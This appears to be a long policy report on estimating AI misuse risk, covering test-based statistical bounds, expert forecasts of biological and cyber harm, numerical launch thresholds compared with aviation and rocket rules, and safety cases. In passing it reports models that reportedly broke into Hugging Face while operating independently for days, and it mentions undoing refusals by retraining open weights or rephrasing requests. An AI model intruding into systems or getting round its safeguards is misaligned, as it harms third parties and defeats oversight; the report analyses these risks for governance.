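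Even when harm is visible, the model may not have caused it. Suppose there are about 1,000 serious cyberattacks a month. In most months, chance alone would move that number by up to about 60 in either direction, so no one could detect from the total that a new model had contributed 20 more. To measure the model's effect, the developer would need to compare the outcome with that of a similar group of people, or a similar world, without the model. An A/B test provides such a group for effects on users, such as flattery or dependence, if the developer measures the right outcome for long enough. It cannot provide one for attacks on third parties, because users with access can harm people in either group.

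The people using the model also change from stage to stage. Companies choose the first testers because they trust them, and the first public users may be mostly enthusiasts. Later users include people who are less careful, more vulnerable or actively hostile, so a clean record with vetted security teams is weak evidence that the model will be safe with them. Existing users also change how they use a model, as OpenAI found with personal advice.

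After an open-weight release, the developer loses even this partial view because, as Techzine points out, people can run copies on their own hardware without an internet connection. The developer may hear of public projects and incidents reported in the news, but it cannot count the interactions, so it has no *n* from which to calculate a bound.

### From hosted access to open weights

If a developer offered a model as a hosted service for a year and saw no serious harm, that record would be weak evidence for publishing the weights, because filters, monitoring and the threat of losing an account protected the service.

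Suppose the filter on a hosted model blocks 99 of every 100 dangerous answers. A million interactions in which no dangerous answer reached a user put an upper bound of 3 in a million on the rate at which such answers get through, but the model may be writing them at up to 100 times that rate. The developer can correct for this by counting the blocked answers in its logs, but it cannot count the answers that the model refused to write and a retrained copy would provide.

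Published weights can also be used indefinitely. Bishop and colleagues' method supports a limited amount of further operation, after which the decision-maker reassesses. If the method has to cover all future use, the confidence it can guarantee falls back to the initial probability that the system has no dangerous faults, however long the hosted stage lasted. For weights that anyone can retrain, that probability may be very low.

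A hosted stage can still be useful before an open-weight release. The developer can learn how many people seek dangerous help, what skilled users can get the model to do, and which weaknesses outside researchers find. If people do serious damage despite the filters and monitoring, the developer has a strong reason not to publish the weights. If nobody does, the developer still has to test what the model can do without those protections.

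## Expert estimates and comparison with earlier models

When a harm has never happened, either in tests or after launch, a developer has no failures to count and must estimate its probability from people's judgement. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) argues that early estimates of AI risk must rely heavily on experts for this reason, and points out that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses expert estimates for the risks of nuclear power plants. Instead of estimating the total risk, a developer can also ask only how much a new model would add to what existing models already make possible.

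### From steps to a single number

Hardly anyone can say from experience whether the yearly chance of an AI-assisted epidemic is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000. Analysts therefore split the event into steps that experts know something about. A virologist may have a view on how many beginners could grow a virus, and a terrorism researcher on how many people would want to. For each step, an expert gives a central estimate and a range, often one they think has a 90% chance of containing the true value. In a Delphi study, the experts compare their answers and reasons, then estimate again.

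The following three-step example uses invented figures:

| Step | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts per year | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| Chance that an attempt produces a working weapon | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| Chance that a working weapon causes a catastrophe | 3.2% | 10% | 32% |

Multiplying the central values gives 0.001 catastrophes a year, or about a 1 in 1,000 chance each year. The low values give about 1 in 300,000, and the high values give 0.32 a year. Three unrelated estimates are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction by that much, however, so analysts usually combine the ranges with a Monte Carlo simulation, which picks a random value for each step from its range, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times.

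In this case there is a shortcut. If each estimate follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the ranges extend 1, 1 and 0.5 powers of ten to either side of the centre. Unrelated errors combine to

√(1² + 1² + 0.5²) = 1.5 powers of ten,

so the 90% range for the result runs from 0.00003 to 0.032 catastrophes a year. The top is 1,000 times the bottom. If the errors are linked, for instance because an expert who underrates the model at one step underrates it at all of them, the range can widen to the full 1 in 300,000 to 0.32. The average result is also about nine times the central one, because a few very high values pull it up. Most of the expected harm therefore comes from the part of the range that experts know least about.

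The result also depends on how the experts' estimates are combined. If one expert says 0.01% and another says 10%, the ordinary average is about 5%, but the geometric mean is about 0.3%. Many surveys report the median, which would not change if the highest estimate in a large group rose from 10% to 50%.

### Estimates of biological risk

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, to estimate the chance that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that the experts' median estimate was 0.3%, or 1.5% assuming that AI had matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

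The experts also considered a world in which AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. Their median estimate was 1.25% without new safeguards and 0.4% with three: closed weights, protection against attempts to get around a model's refusals, and a legal requirement that DNA suppliers screen customers and orders. The developer of an open-weight model cannot rely on the 0.4% estimate, because publishing the weights removes the first safeguard and makes the second easy to undo.

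Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, shows how to build such a figure from separate factors. The scenario is an attack by one to five people that starts an epidemic and kills more than 10,000. Righetti divides the population into biologists with laboratory doctorates, science and engineering graduates, and everyone else. The model multiplies each group's size by the share who could make a virus, the share who would get past obstacles such as DNA screening and the police, the share who would try in a given year, and the chance that the virus spreads. A sixth factor, the number of deaths, turns the probability into expected harm.

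Righetti then supposes that AI enables another 10% of the graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and helps people plan attacks. This multiplies the number of capable people by 11, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the risk only by seven. Most of the newly capable people belong to groups that Righetti thinks are less likely to try.

The steps also interact. In the model, raising only the graduates' laboratory success rate to 10% keeps expected deaths below 10,000 a year, and raising only the share who attempt an attack to one in a million keeps them below 33,000. Raising both brings expected deaths above 100,000 a year. An uplift trial measures ability, so it would miss much of this increase if AI also made people more willing to attempt an attack.

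Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their medians were close to Righetti's, but for some steps one reviewer's 90% range did not overlap with another's. The agreement is weak confirmation, because the reviewers had read a draft with Righetti's figures before giving their own.

A later survey shows the disagreement more clearly. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists about an outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion in damage. The table compares their answers with those from the other exercises, although each exercise defined the event differently.

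| Source | Yearly chance | Chance with more capable AI | What the AI is assumed to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute's 46 experts | 0.3% | 1.5% | Match top virologists on a test |
| Righetti (90% range) | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15–13%) | Help with laboratory work and planning |
| Righetti's 11 reviewers (90% range) | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) | The same |
| Parry and colleagues' 77 respondents (middle half) | 0.3% (0.005–1%) | 0.7% | Make novices five times as likely to succeed at laboratory tasks |

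A quarter of Parry and colleagues' respondents put the risk at 1 in 100 or more, and another quarter put it at 1 in 20,000 or less. Although the medians are similar, estimates vary so much that a developer could find a qualified expert to support almost any decision.

### Estimates of cyber risk

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of cyberattacks, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, led the project. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage a successful attempt causes.

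To estimate an attack's chance of success, Murray and colleagues split it into tactics from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking methods, and assume the attacker must succeed at every one. Small improvements can then have a large combined effect. If AI raised the chance of success at each of ten tactics from 50% to 60%, the chance of completing all ten would rise sixfold, from 0.1% to 0.6%.

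The researchers used historical data to estimate the risk without AI. Nine cybersecurity experts then estimated, for one of the nine scenarios, how each factor would change if AI could solve tasks of a given difficulty from two hacking benchmarks. They did this in two rounds with a discussion in between. To get more estimates, the researchers also had language models act as experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values. AI of the time raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios. The two benchmarks did not cover every step of an attack, and the researchers found no benchmark for deceiving people, which many attacks depend on.

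The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities, which cannot exceed 100%. They also disagreed more as the benchmark tasks got harder, so they disagreed most about the abilities that future models might have. The simulated experts gave similar probabilities to the humans, but often estimated much smaller effects on quantities. They were also more certain, especially about highly capable AI. A developer who replaced human experts with simulated ones to save money could therefore get a lower and narrower risk estimate for the most powerful models.

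Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet. They published the numbers so that experts could identify the assumptions on which they disagree, which is a more realistic use for such a model than approving a release.

### How far to trust the experts

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study, most participants did not expect AI to match the top virologists on the troubleshooting test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. In 2026, the institute said in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research…* that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating AI progress.

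Yet experts overestimated how much AI would help novices in a laboratory. Parry and colleagues asked their respondents to predict the results of the 2025 biology trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The median prediction was that 27% of the novices with AI would complete the three core tasks, but only 5.2% did. Virologists, who knew the work best, predicted 40%, and superforecasters predicted 16%. Parry and colleagues caution against drawing firm conclusions from a single noisy trial.

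The two errors affect a risk estimate in opposite directions. Someone who expects AI to improve slowly but thinks any improvement will be very useful to novices might reach a reasonable overall estimate by luck. A developer cannot correct for both errors by raising or lowering every estimate.

Conditional forecasts can differ from estimates made after the condition is met. In the 2025 study, the experts' median risk was 1.5% if AI passed the virology test. AI had passed it before Parry and colleagues ran their survey, but the median there was 0.3%. The groups and the questions differed, so this does not prove that either figure was wrong. Still, a developer who used the 1.5% without adjustment would have assumed a risk five times as high as the later survey's median.

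Learning the trial's results lowered the estimates of outbreak risk only slightly. Among the 65 people who answered a second survey, the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. Their answers were closer together than before, but they had also seen each other's forecasts, so the closer agreement may not mean the estimates were more accurate.

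Good forecasters are well calibrated, meaning that events they give a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. Researchers can check this within a few years on questions about elections or wars, but not for a forecast that an outbreak has a 0.3% chance of happening each year. The chance of ten years without an outbreak is 97% if the yearly risk is 0.3%, and 74% if it is 3%. Such a decade is therefore only 1.3 times as likely under the lower figure, and ruling out the higher one with 95% confidence would take about a century without an outbreak.

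A tournament record is also weak evidence of skill at estimating small probabilities, because of how organisers score forecasts. A common method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome. Someone who gives 60% to an event with a true chance of 70% loses 0.01 points on average. Someone who gives 1% to an event with a true chance of 0.01% loses only about 0.0001, despite being wrong by a factor of 100. A forecaster could win a tournament while making errors of that size on every rare event. Righetti also notes that experts using similar models have reached vastly different conclusions about nuclear terrorism and laboratory accidents.

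### What existing models can show about a new one

A year of public use with no serious harm traced to a model is only weak evidence that models of similar ability will not cause a catastrophe. Even if ten comparable models had each been available for a year without a catastrophe, and their risks were independent, this would rule out only a yearly risk above 26% per model at 95% confidence. The models may also have caused harm that is hidden or has not yet appeared.

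A better argument is that the new model adds little risk, because anyone who wanted to misuse it could already use the old one. This argument about marginal risk does not depend on the old model having a clean record, and it can hold even if the old model is dangerous. The developer has to show that the new model would not be much more useful to an attacker, which it can test by comparing the two directly, as OpenAI did before publishing gpt-oss.

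Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* (version 2, April 2026) makes such comparisons a regular part of the company's decisions. For each frontier model, Meta selects a "reference class" of comparable models, from Meta and other companies, based on factors such as expected capabilities, planned form of release and computing power. It tests these models too and publishes the results in its reports. Before deployment, it also considers reported incidents involving other relevant models. Because Meta chooses the class, the reference class problem also applies here.

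The framework uses more than one baseline. It covers only catastrophes that people with existing tools could not cause without general-purpose AI. But it defines an uplift study as a comparison with people who have existing resources, including existing AI models. Suppose attackers succeed 1% of the time without AI, 3% with the models already available, and 3.3% with the new one. AI as a whole would then have more than tripled the chance of success, but releasing the new model would raise it by only a tenth over existing models.

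The best reason to use the smaller figure is that withholding a model has little effect when an equal one is already public. An attacker who cannot get the new model will download the other and do just as well, while everybody else loses the new model's benefits. This argument is strong if the two models are equal for an attacker's purposes, including price and how easily people can modify them, and if combining them gives no advantage.

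The existing model used for comparison must also be as hard to withdraw as the new one, so an open-weight release needs to be compared with other open-weight models. If the existing model is a hosted service, its developer can still restrict it, so publishing the new model's weights would add risk even if both models got the same test scores.

### When every release is a small step

Suppose the risk of a catastrophe is 1% a year without AI, and developers release any model that raises the current risk by no more than a fifth. If ten releases each raise it by a fifth, the risk reaches 6.2% a year. The tenth release adds about one percentage point, as much as the entire risk before AI, but still meets the rule because the baseline has risen. Each increase would be hard to detect in tests, since even the Cambridge trial had less than an even chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

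A company can also justify releasing a model by arguing that it is only slightly more capable than a rival's, and the rival can then do the same. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, assessed the safety policies of 12 companies and found that several measure risk relative to competitors. They warn that this could let standards weaken across the industry. A stated maximum for total risk would make such weakening visible, but every company scored below 25% for defining one.

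The first developer to reach a dangerous level of ability cannot argue that withholding its model is pointless, because no equal model is public yet. That developer's decision matters most, since everyone who follows can point to its release. If it publishes weights, it creates a permanent baseline for the whole industry, so it should consider the later releases that this would make easier to justify when it weighs the consequences of publishing.

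The first developer may argue that a rival will publish an equal model in six months anyway. If so, releasing now only brings the danger forward by six months. But defenders lose that time, which they could have used to repair software or start screening DNA orders. The rival may also have been waiting for somebody else to release first.

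## Harm rates as a condition for launch

A series of releases that each add a little risk can raise the total to a level that nobody would have accepted at the start. A developer or regulator could prevent this with a rate-based threshold, which is the maximum harm rate at which a model may launch or stay in service. Regulators of aircraft and rockets have used numerical limits for decades, but they had data that AI developers lack.

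### Limits for aircraft and rockets

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires that any failure that would normally destroy an airliner be "extremely improbable". Its guidance for manufacturers, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), defines this as a chance of about one in a billion or less per flight hour. British regulators derived the figure in the 1960s while certifying the Concorde. They believed that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours and roughly estimated that faults in the design of aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They concluded that such faults should cause fewer than one severe accident per 10 million hours. To avoid checking every hazard against a shared total, they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share of that limit, or one in a billion per flight hour.

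The 10% and the 100 were rough assumptions, but the FAA has kept the resulting figure because aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe over decades of flying. Designers must also make sure that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, and even a calculation that meets the limit is not enough if experience indicates that such a failure can happen. The FAA considers it infeasible to calculate the probability of errors by pilots and mechanics, so manufacturers have to show by other means that people will notice a warning and respond correctly.

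A rocket launch is closer to the release of a model, because the operator has to decide about a single event, often with a new vehicle. *Safety criteria*, part of the US launch rules published online in the eCFR, limits the expected number of casualties among the general public to 1 in 10,000 per launch, and the risk to any one person to 1 in a million. The expected number is the sum of each possible number of casualties multiplied by its probability. The operator cannot observe it in a single launch, so has to calculate it from the chance that the rocket fails at each stage of flight, where the debris would fall, and how many people are there.

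For a rocket with fewer than two flights, the operator must account for the performance of other rockets developed and launched in similar circumstances. FAA's *Changing the Collective Risk Limits for Launches and Reentries* (2016) gives the example of a new rocket that has flown twice without failing. One accepted method estimates its chance of failure at 28%, with about a 20% chance that the true figure is at least twice that. Such a rocket can still meet the limit of 0.0001 casualties on average if a failure would cause no more than 0.00036 on average (0.0001/0.28), which is possible over an empty ocean. The operator can also clear people from the danger area and destroy the rocket if it leaves its course.

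A clean record alone could not show that launches meet the limit. The US Air Force conducted more than 5,000 launches under an earlier limit. Even if none of them had hurt a member of the public, the zero-failure bound on the chance of harm would be 6 in 10,000 per launch, six times the present limit on expected casualties. Most of the confidence that launches meet the limit comes from parts of the calculation that engineers can check separately, such as winds, explosions, population counts and past launch failures. Past failures still leave some uncertainty. The Delta II rocket had failed nine times in 227 launches before one of its missions, and estimates of its chance of failure from valid methods ranged from below 2% to above 4%.

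AI developers have no long list of comparable releases with known consequences, and no well-tested theory of how a bad answer leads to a death. The models of biological and cyber risk described above follow the same logic as a launch calculation, but use expert estimates where rocket engineers have measurements. Developers could still adopt one of the launch rules now, which requires the operator to compare the data from each flight with the assumptions in its safety analysis and resolve any inconsistency before the vehicle flies again.

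Other fields have no common risk limit to copy for frontier AI. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites a survey of limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people. The acceptable probability ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year, depending on the industry and country.

### What AI companies and lawmakers use instead

Most AI companies use capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have published policies for keeping severe risks acceptable. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues found that the early policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all defined their thresholds by capability, and that no company appeared to have a clear limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. A year later, Stelling and colleagues found that none of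 the twelve companies they assessed came close to defining a maximum for total risk.

OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for hacking is a typical example of a threshold defined without a harm rate. According to OpenAI, a model reaches it if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and develop working attacks on them without human help. A model also reaches it if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. The threshold can therefore be used before launch, when nobody knows how many people will use the model or for what. OpenAI applied it cautiously when it said it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical.

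A capability threshold can still leave room for interpretation. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model that OpenAI treated as High risk for hacking. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…* (2026) reports that experts accused OpenAI of leaving out safeguards against misalignment that its own policy required. OpenAI replied that the policy required them only for models that could also operate independently over long periods, and that this one had not demonstrated that ability. The models that broke into Hugging Face in July reportedly operated independently for days. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in August it was rewriting the policy, most of which dated from 2023, because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds.

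Laws often define how severe an event must be to count as catastrophic. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, defines a catastrophic risk partly as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition sets no maximum probability for such an incident. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. As Koessler and colleagues note, the Act calls for developers' precautions to reflect the severity and probability of the risks, but it does not specify what probability is unacceptable.

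xAI, the developer of Grok, did publish numerical limits. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), dated August, announced "quantitative thresholds". A critical post on the forum LessWrong, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, quotes two of them: a model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 "restricted queries", and to be dishonest less than 1 time in 2 on a test called MASK.

These rates measure how models respond to test requests rather than how much harm they cause. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) describes measuring a similar response rate. The company wrote thousands of requests that showed clear criminal intent, translated them into several languages, and had another model judge whether Grok refused. The result depends on which requests are included, so adding some that every model refuses would lower the rate without making Grok safer.

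It also leaves out how often people make restricted requests and what they do with the answers. Suppose that people have 10 billion conversations with the model in a year and that 1 in 10,000 contains a restricted request. That would be 1 million restricted requests, and a model that answers 1 in 20 would answer 50,000 of them. Someone who keeps rephrasing a refused request would have a better than 1 in 20 chance of getting an answer.

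Even these limits left room for judgement. In an explanation quoted in the LessWrong post, xAI said the MASK results of Grok Code Fast 1 were not a serious concern because the model was for coding, although the limit made no exception for coding models. The FAA also grants exceptions, but it publishes them as waivers. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), in force since 30 June, no longer includes either number in its rule for accepting risk. Instead, the company reviews "risk tiers", adds a safety margin, and makes an overall judgement based on all available evidence.

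### From tolerated harm to the number of tests

To turn a tolerated amount of harm into a testing requirement, a developer needs three numbers. Let *N* be the number of conversations in a year, *H* the number of severe harms that the developer is willing to expect in that year, and *c* the number of severe harms per bad answer. The tolerated rate of bad answers is then

*p* = *H*/(*Nc*).

By the rule of three, the number of clean trials needed to show with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher is

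*n* = 3/*p* = 3*Nc*/*H*.

Suppose there are 10 billion conversations a year, the developer accepts one expected severe harm a year, and one bad answer in 10,000 leads to such a harm. The developer can then tolerate 10,000 bad answers a year, or one per million conversations, and needs about 3 million trials without a bad answer. If one bad answer in 100 leads to severe harm, the developer can tolerate only 100 bad answers a year, or one per 100 million conversations, and needs about 300 million such trials.

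An automated test could run 3 million conversations, but it is much harder to make them representative of how people will use the model, and even a small share of unfamiliar situations can account for most of the bound. It is also hard to choose between assuming that 1 in 10,000 bad answers leads to harm and assuming that 1 in 100 does, a choice that changes the requirement by a factor of 100. Developers rarely learn what people did with a bad answer, and the share that leads to harm is probably very different for wrong medical advice and for instructions on making a weapon.

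Tolerating one expected severe harm a year is also less strict than it may sound, because if harms are independent, it allows a 63% chance of at least one. A developer that wanted no more than a 1% chance of any severe harm would have to lower *H* to about 0.01, which raises the requirement from 3 million trials to 300 million. Applying the limit for rocket launches, with each severe harm counted as one casualty, would lower *H* to 0.0001 and require 30 billion clean trials, three times the number of conversations the developer expects in the whole year. Testing alone therefore could not demonstrate a comparable level of safety, though the launch limit may not be right for AI, since a year of a popular service affects far more people than a rocket launch and may bring larger benefits.

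A model whose true rate is exactly at the limit of one bad answer per million conversations has only a 5% chance of passing a test that requires 3 million conversations without one. To have a 90% chance of passing, its rate must be about 28 times lower than the limit. The developer can make a model with a rate below the limit more likely to pass by running more conversations and allowing one bad answer. One bad answer in about 4.7 million conversations supports the same limit as none in 3 million, provided the developer chose the larger number in advance.

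### The choices inside a threshold

A limit of "one in a million" means little until someone specifies what to count. Suppose a developer tests 2 million conversations with five replies each and finds five bad replies, each in a different conversation. Suppose also that the average user has 20 conversations a year. The table compares this result with a limit of one per million under different definitions of what to count.

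| What the limit applies to | Result per million | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 2.5 | Fail |
| Replies | 0.5 | Pass |
| Users, over a year | 50 | Fail |
| Replies, using the 95% upper bound | 1.05 | Fail |
| Replies, counting only the one answer that could have killed someone | 0.1 | Pass |
| Replies in a language that accounts for 2% of use and two of the bad answers | 10 | Fail |

If a developer switches from counting harm per conversation to counting it per reply but keeps the same numerical limit, a model that failed can pass without having changed. Converting the limit as well prevents this. At five replies per conversation, a limit of one bad answer per million conversations becomes 0.2 per million replies, and the model fails under both measures.

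The FAA made such a change openly in 2016. It had limited expected casualties to 30 in a million each for debris, toxic gases and blast. The new limit was 100 in a million for the three hazards combined. A launch with an expected 50 in a million from debris and none from the other two would have failed under the old rule but would pass under the new one. The agency also began rounding estimates to one significant digit, so anything up to 149 in a million now counts as 100. ACTA, a company that commented on the proposal, objected that this effectively raised the limit by 50%. The FAA answered that the difference between 100 and 149 in a million was not meaningful. For one Falcon 9 flight, two methods it considered equally valid had given failure probabilities about 40% apart.

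ACTA was right that riskier launches could now pass, but the FAA had a reasonable case that nobody could reliably tell which launches those were. Companies and the public could argue about the change before it took effect, whereas outsiders have no such opportunity if an AI company chooses the unit itself after seeing the test results.

The invented test contained only ordinary conversations. Suppose 1 in 1,000 real conversations comes from someone trying to get dangerous help, and 1% of them succeed. These attempts would add 10 bad answers per million conversations to the 2.5 the test found. The people who received these answers would also be more likely than other users to do harm, so *c* would be higher for them. A developer can set a separate limit for attacks, but attackers adapt, so their success rate may change after the test.

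A limit also needs a period over which harm is counted and a rule for deciding which harms the model caused. Koessler and colleagues suggest that 12 months might suit companies' yearly planning, but point out that this would miss the harm from someone who needs several years to develop a biological weapon. They also think the rule should at least require that the harm would not have happened without the model. For dangers that already existed, they usually prefer to limit marginal risk, the risk the model adds, expressed as an absolute increase, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

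The total expected harm depends on how many releases the limit covers. If ten companies each release ten models a year, and each release is allowed to cause one expected severe harm, the public could bear 100 expected severe harms a year. To cap the total at one, somebody would have to divide that limit among all the releases, as the British regulators divided their limit among 100 possible failures. No company can do this alone, because it doesn't control how many models its competitors release.

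### Three uses of a limit

A developer that will launch a model only if its harm rate is below a set limit needs evidence of that before the public has used the model. It should therefore compare the limit with an upper bound on the rate instead of its best estimate, and hold the model back if it cannot get the bound below the limit. Replays of past conversations can be used to estimate the rate of fairly common misbehaviour, but these forecasts have sometimes been badly wrong, so they need a wide margin.

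When the limit is used as a trigger for rollback, it applies to what the developer observes after launch. Suppose the developer grades a random 1% of 10 billion conversations a year, or about 274,000 a day, and withdraws the model on any day when it finds three or more bad answers in that sample. If the true rate is one bad answer per million conversations, the developer would withdraw the model by mistake about once a year. If the rate is ten per million, it has about an even chance of withdrawing the model on the first day, after users have received about 270 bad answers. If one in 10,000 bad answers causes severe harm, the expected number of severe harms by then would be about 0.03, so the developer would probably act in time. If one in 100 does, the expected number would be nearly three, and some people would be harmed even with a fast rollback.

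The US rocket launch rules set conditions for aborting a flight that would also suit rolling back a model release. The operator must decide in advance which measurements will trigger an abort, and allow for the abort system's delay and possible failure. It must also avoid an abort that would put more people at risk than continuing the flight. If tracking data become invalid and the rocket might cross a safety limit, the system must end the flight. Similarly, a hosted model would be restricted when monitoring stops working, unless people depend on it so heavily that withdrawing it suddenly would be more dangerous.

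A developer can also use the limit to decide how fast to widen access. After *n* conversations without a bad answer, the bound on the rate of bad answers is 3/*n*. The next *m* conversations should therefore produce at most 3*m*/*n* bad answers and 3*mc*/*n* severe harms, where *c* is the chance that a bad answer leads to severe harm. If the developer accepts 0.01 expected severe harms per step, then after a million clean conversations it can allow another 33 million if *c* is 1 in 10,000, but only about 330,000 if *c* is 1 in 100. A single bad answer in the first million would reduce both allowances by more than a third. This calculation assumes that new users resemble earlier ones and that the developer can recognise bad answers quickly, even if their consequences take months to appear.

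A rollback trigger cannot protect an open-weight release because the developer can neither measure the harm rate across all copies nor withdraw them. The developer also cannot slow the spread of access after publication. Of the three uses of a harm rate, only the launch gate remains, and it would have to cover all future use. If the tolerated number of harms stayed the same, ten years of use at 10 billion conversations a year would require ten times as many harm-free trials as one year. Those trials would provide little evidence about copies that other people have retrained to answer every request.

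To protect people outside controlled areas from a severe accident, the launch rules require an operator without an abort system to show either that any foreseeable failure would cause at most 0.001 expected casualties, or that the rocket has demonstrated enough reliability. For open weights, the first option would mean showing that the model lacks the ability to help cause a catastrophe even after someone removes its refusals. A refusal rate can't show this because it doesn't measure what the model is able to do.

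### Whether a number should decide

Koessler and colleagues recommend combining risk thresholds with capability thresholds. A company would first state how much risk is acceptable, for example a maximum increase in the yearly chance of a certain kind of attack. It would then set its capability thresholds by working out which model capabilities would push the risk above that level. Launch decisions would depend mainly on the capability thresholds, because tests of what a model can do are much more reliable than estimates of the harm that will follow.

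Suppose a company tolerates an extra 0.1 percentage points in the yearly chance of a biological attack. It estimates that 100 people a year make a serious attempt, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding, so the existing risk is about 0.1% a year. Doubling each person's chance of success would add the full 0.1 points. The capability threshold is therefore a doubling of a novice's chance of success, and the company needs a test that can detect it. The Cambridge laboratory trial would not be enough, because it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. If there were only 10 attempts a year, the same tolerance would allow an elevenfold increase in each person's chance of success, which is much easier to detect.

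To do the calculation, the company has to explain why it set its capability threshold where it did. Without this calculation, according to Koessler and colleagues, companies mostly ask whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm and not how likely that is, which can make a threshold too strict. Companies may also accept much more risk in one area than in another without noticing. Setting a risk limit in advance makes it harder for a company to decide that a finished model's risk must be acceptable, whatever it is.

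Those arguments also support basing the launch decision directly on the estimated harm. A direct limit on harm takes account of scale. If the number of users grows tenfold, so does the expected number of bad answers, but the model's capabilities stay the same, so it crosses no capability threshold. A direct limit also lets companies choose how to meet it, so a regulator need not prescribe safeguards that may soon be out of date. It can work well for frequent, limited harms on a hosted service, where the developer can count bad answers and correct its estimate within weeks.

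For catastrophes, the main objection is that falsely precise estimates can hide how much they depend on judgement. A launch report might give the expected harm as 0.8 against a limit of 1, but changing *c* from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 would raise it to 80. Koessler and colleagues concede that a company could use this uncertainty to produce the result it wants and make that result look more plausible. They suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that companies use outside assessors and have different people estimate each step of an attack, so that nobody can easily aim for a particular total. These precautions make deliberate manipulation harder, but they don't provide the missing data about rare events.

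The aviation limit also began with invented numbers. It became trustworthy because aircraft flew under it for decades and regulators could compare the actual accident rate with the one they had assumed. The same process could work for limits on bad medical advice from a chatbot, but not for a limit on AI-enabled epidemics. Many years without an epidemic would be consistent with very different levels of risk, and an epidemic might be the first clear sign that the limit was too loose.

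Until risk estimates improve, Koessler and colleagues therefore want thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them. A company that exceeded a threshold might have to run more thorough tests, or to notify its board or a regulator, who could have the power to stop the release. Many industries use two limits instead of one. For a British nuclear plant, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between those limits, the general British rule is to keep reducing the risk until the cost of further reductions would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

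Two limits would help with AI only if the range of risk estimates were narrower than the gap between the limits. The British limits differ by a factor of 100, but even the middle half of the outbreak risk estimates in the survey by Parry and colleagues spanned a factor of 200. A company could still publish its limit, its estimate for each step and the range of plausible values. If the release would be acceptable at one end of that range and unacceptable at the other, whoever approves it should have to explain which assumptions they accepted and why.

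## Safety cases and outside review

Companies in several industries already have to explain which assumptions they accepted and why in a safety case, a written, structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, and carmakers and healthcare organisations later adopted it.

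AI developers have many kinds of evidence to draw on. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists model tests, outside research, market analyses, expert advice, experience with other deployed models and monitoring after release. The list does not specify what to do when the results of an uplift trial are reassuring but experts are still worried. A safety case requires the developer to explain how each piece of evidence bears on the decision.

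### A short case for a hosted release

The argument starts with a top claim about one system, one use and one period. The developer divides this claim into sub-claims that together would make it true. For each sub-claim, the developer gives evidence, explains why it is sufficient and states any assumptions. The developer also looks for defeaters, which are reasons the argument might fail. A defeater can contradict a sub-claim directly, or it can be a reason the sub-claim doesn't follow even if the evidence is accurate. For example, an eight-week trial may have measured novices' success correctly, but an attacker could keep working for a year.

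Suppose tests suggest that a new model could help trained biologists make a weapon but would help novices little. The developer wants to host the model for the public for six months. The top claim in its safety case is that the added risk of a biological attack would stay below a limit the developer chose beforehand.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Possible defeater | If the developer publishes the weights |
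|---|---|---|---|
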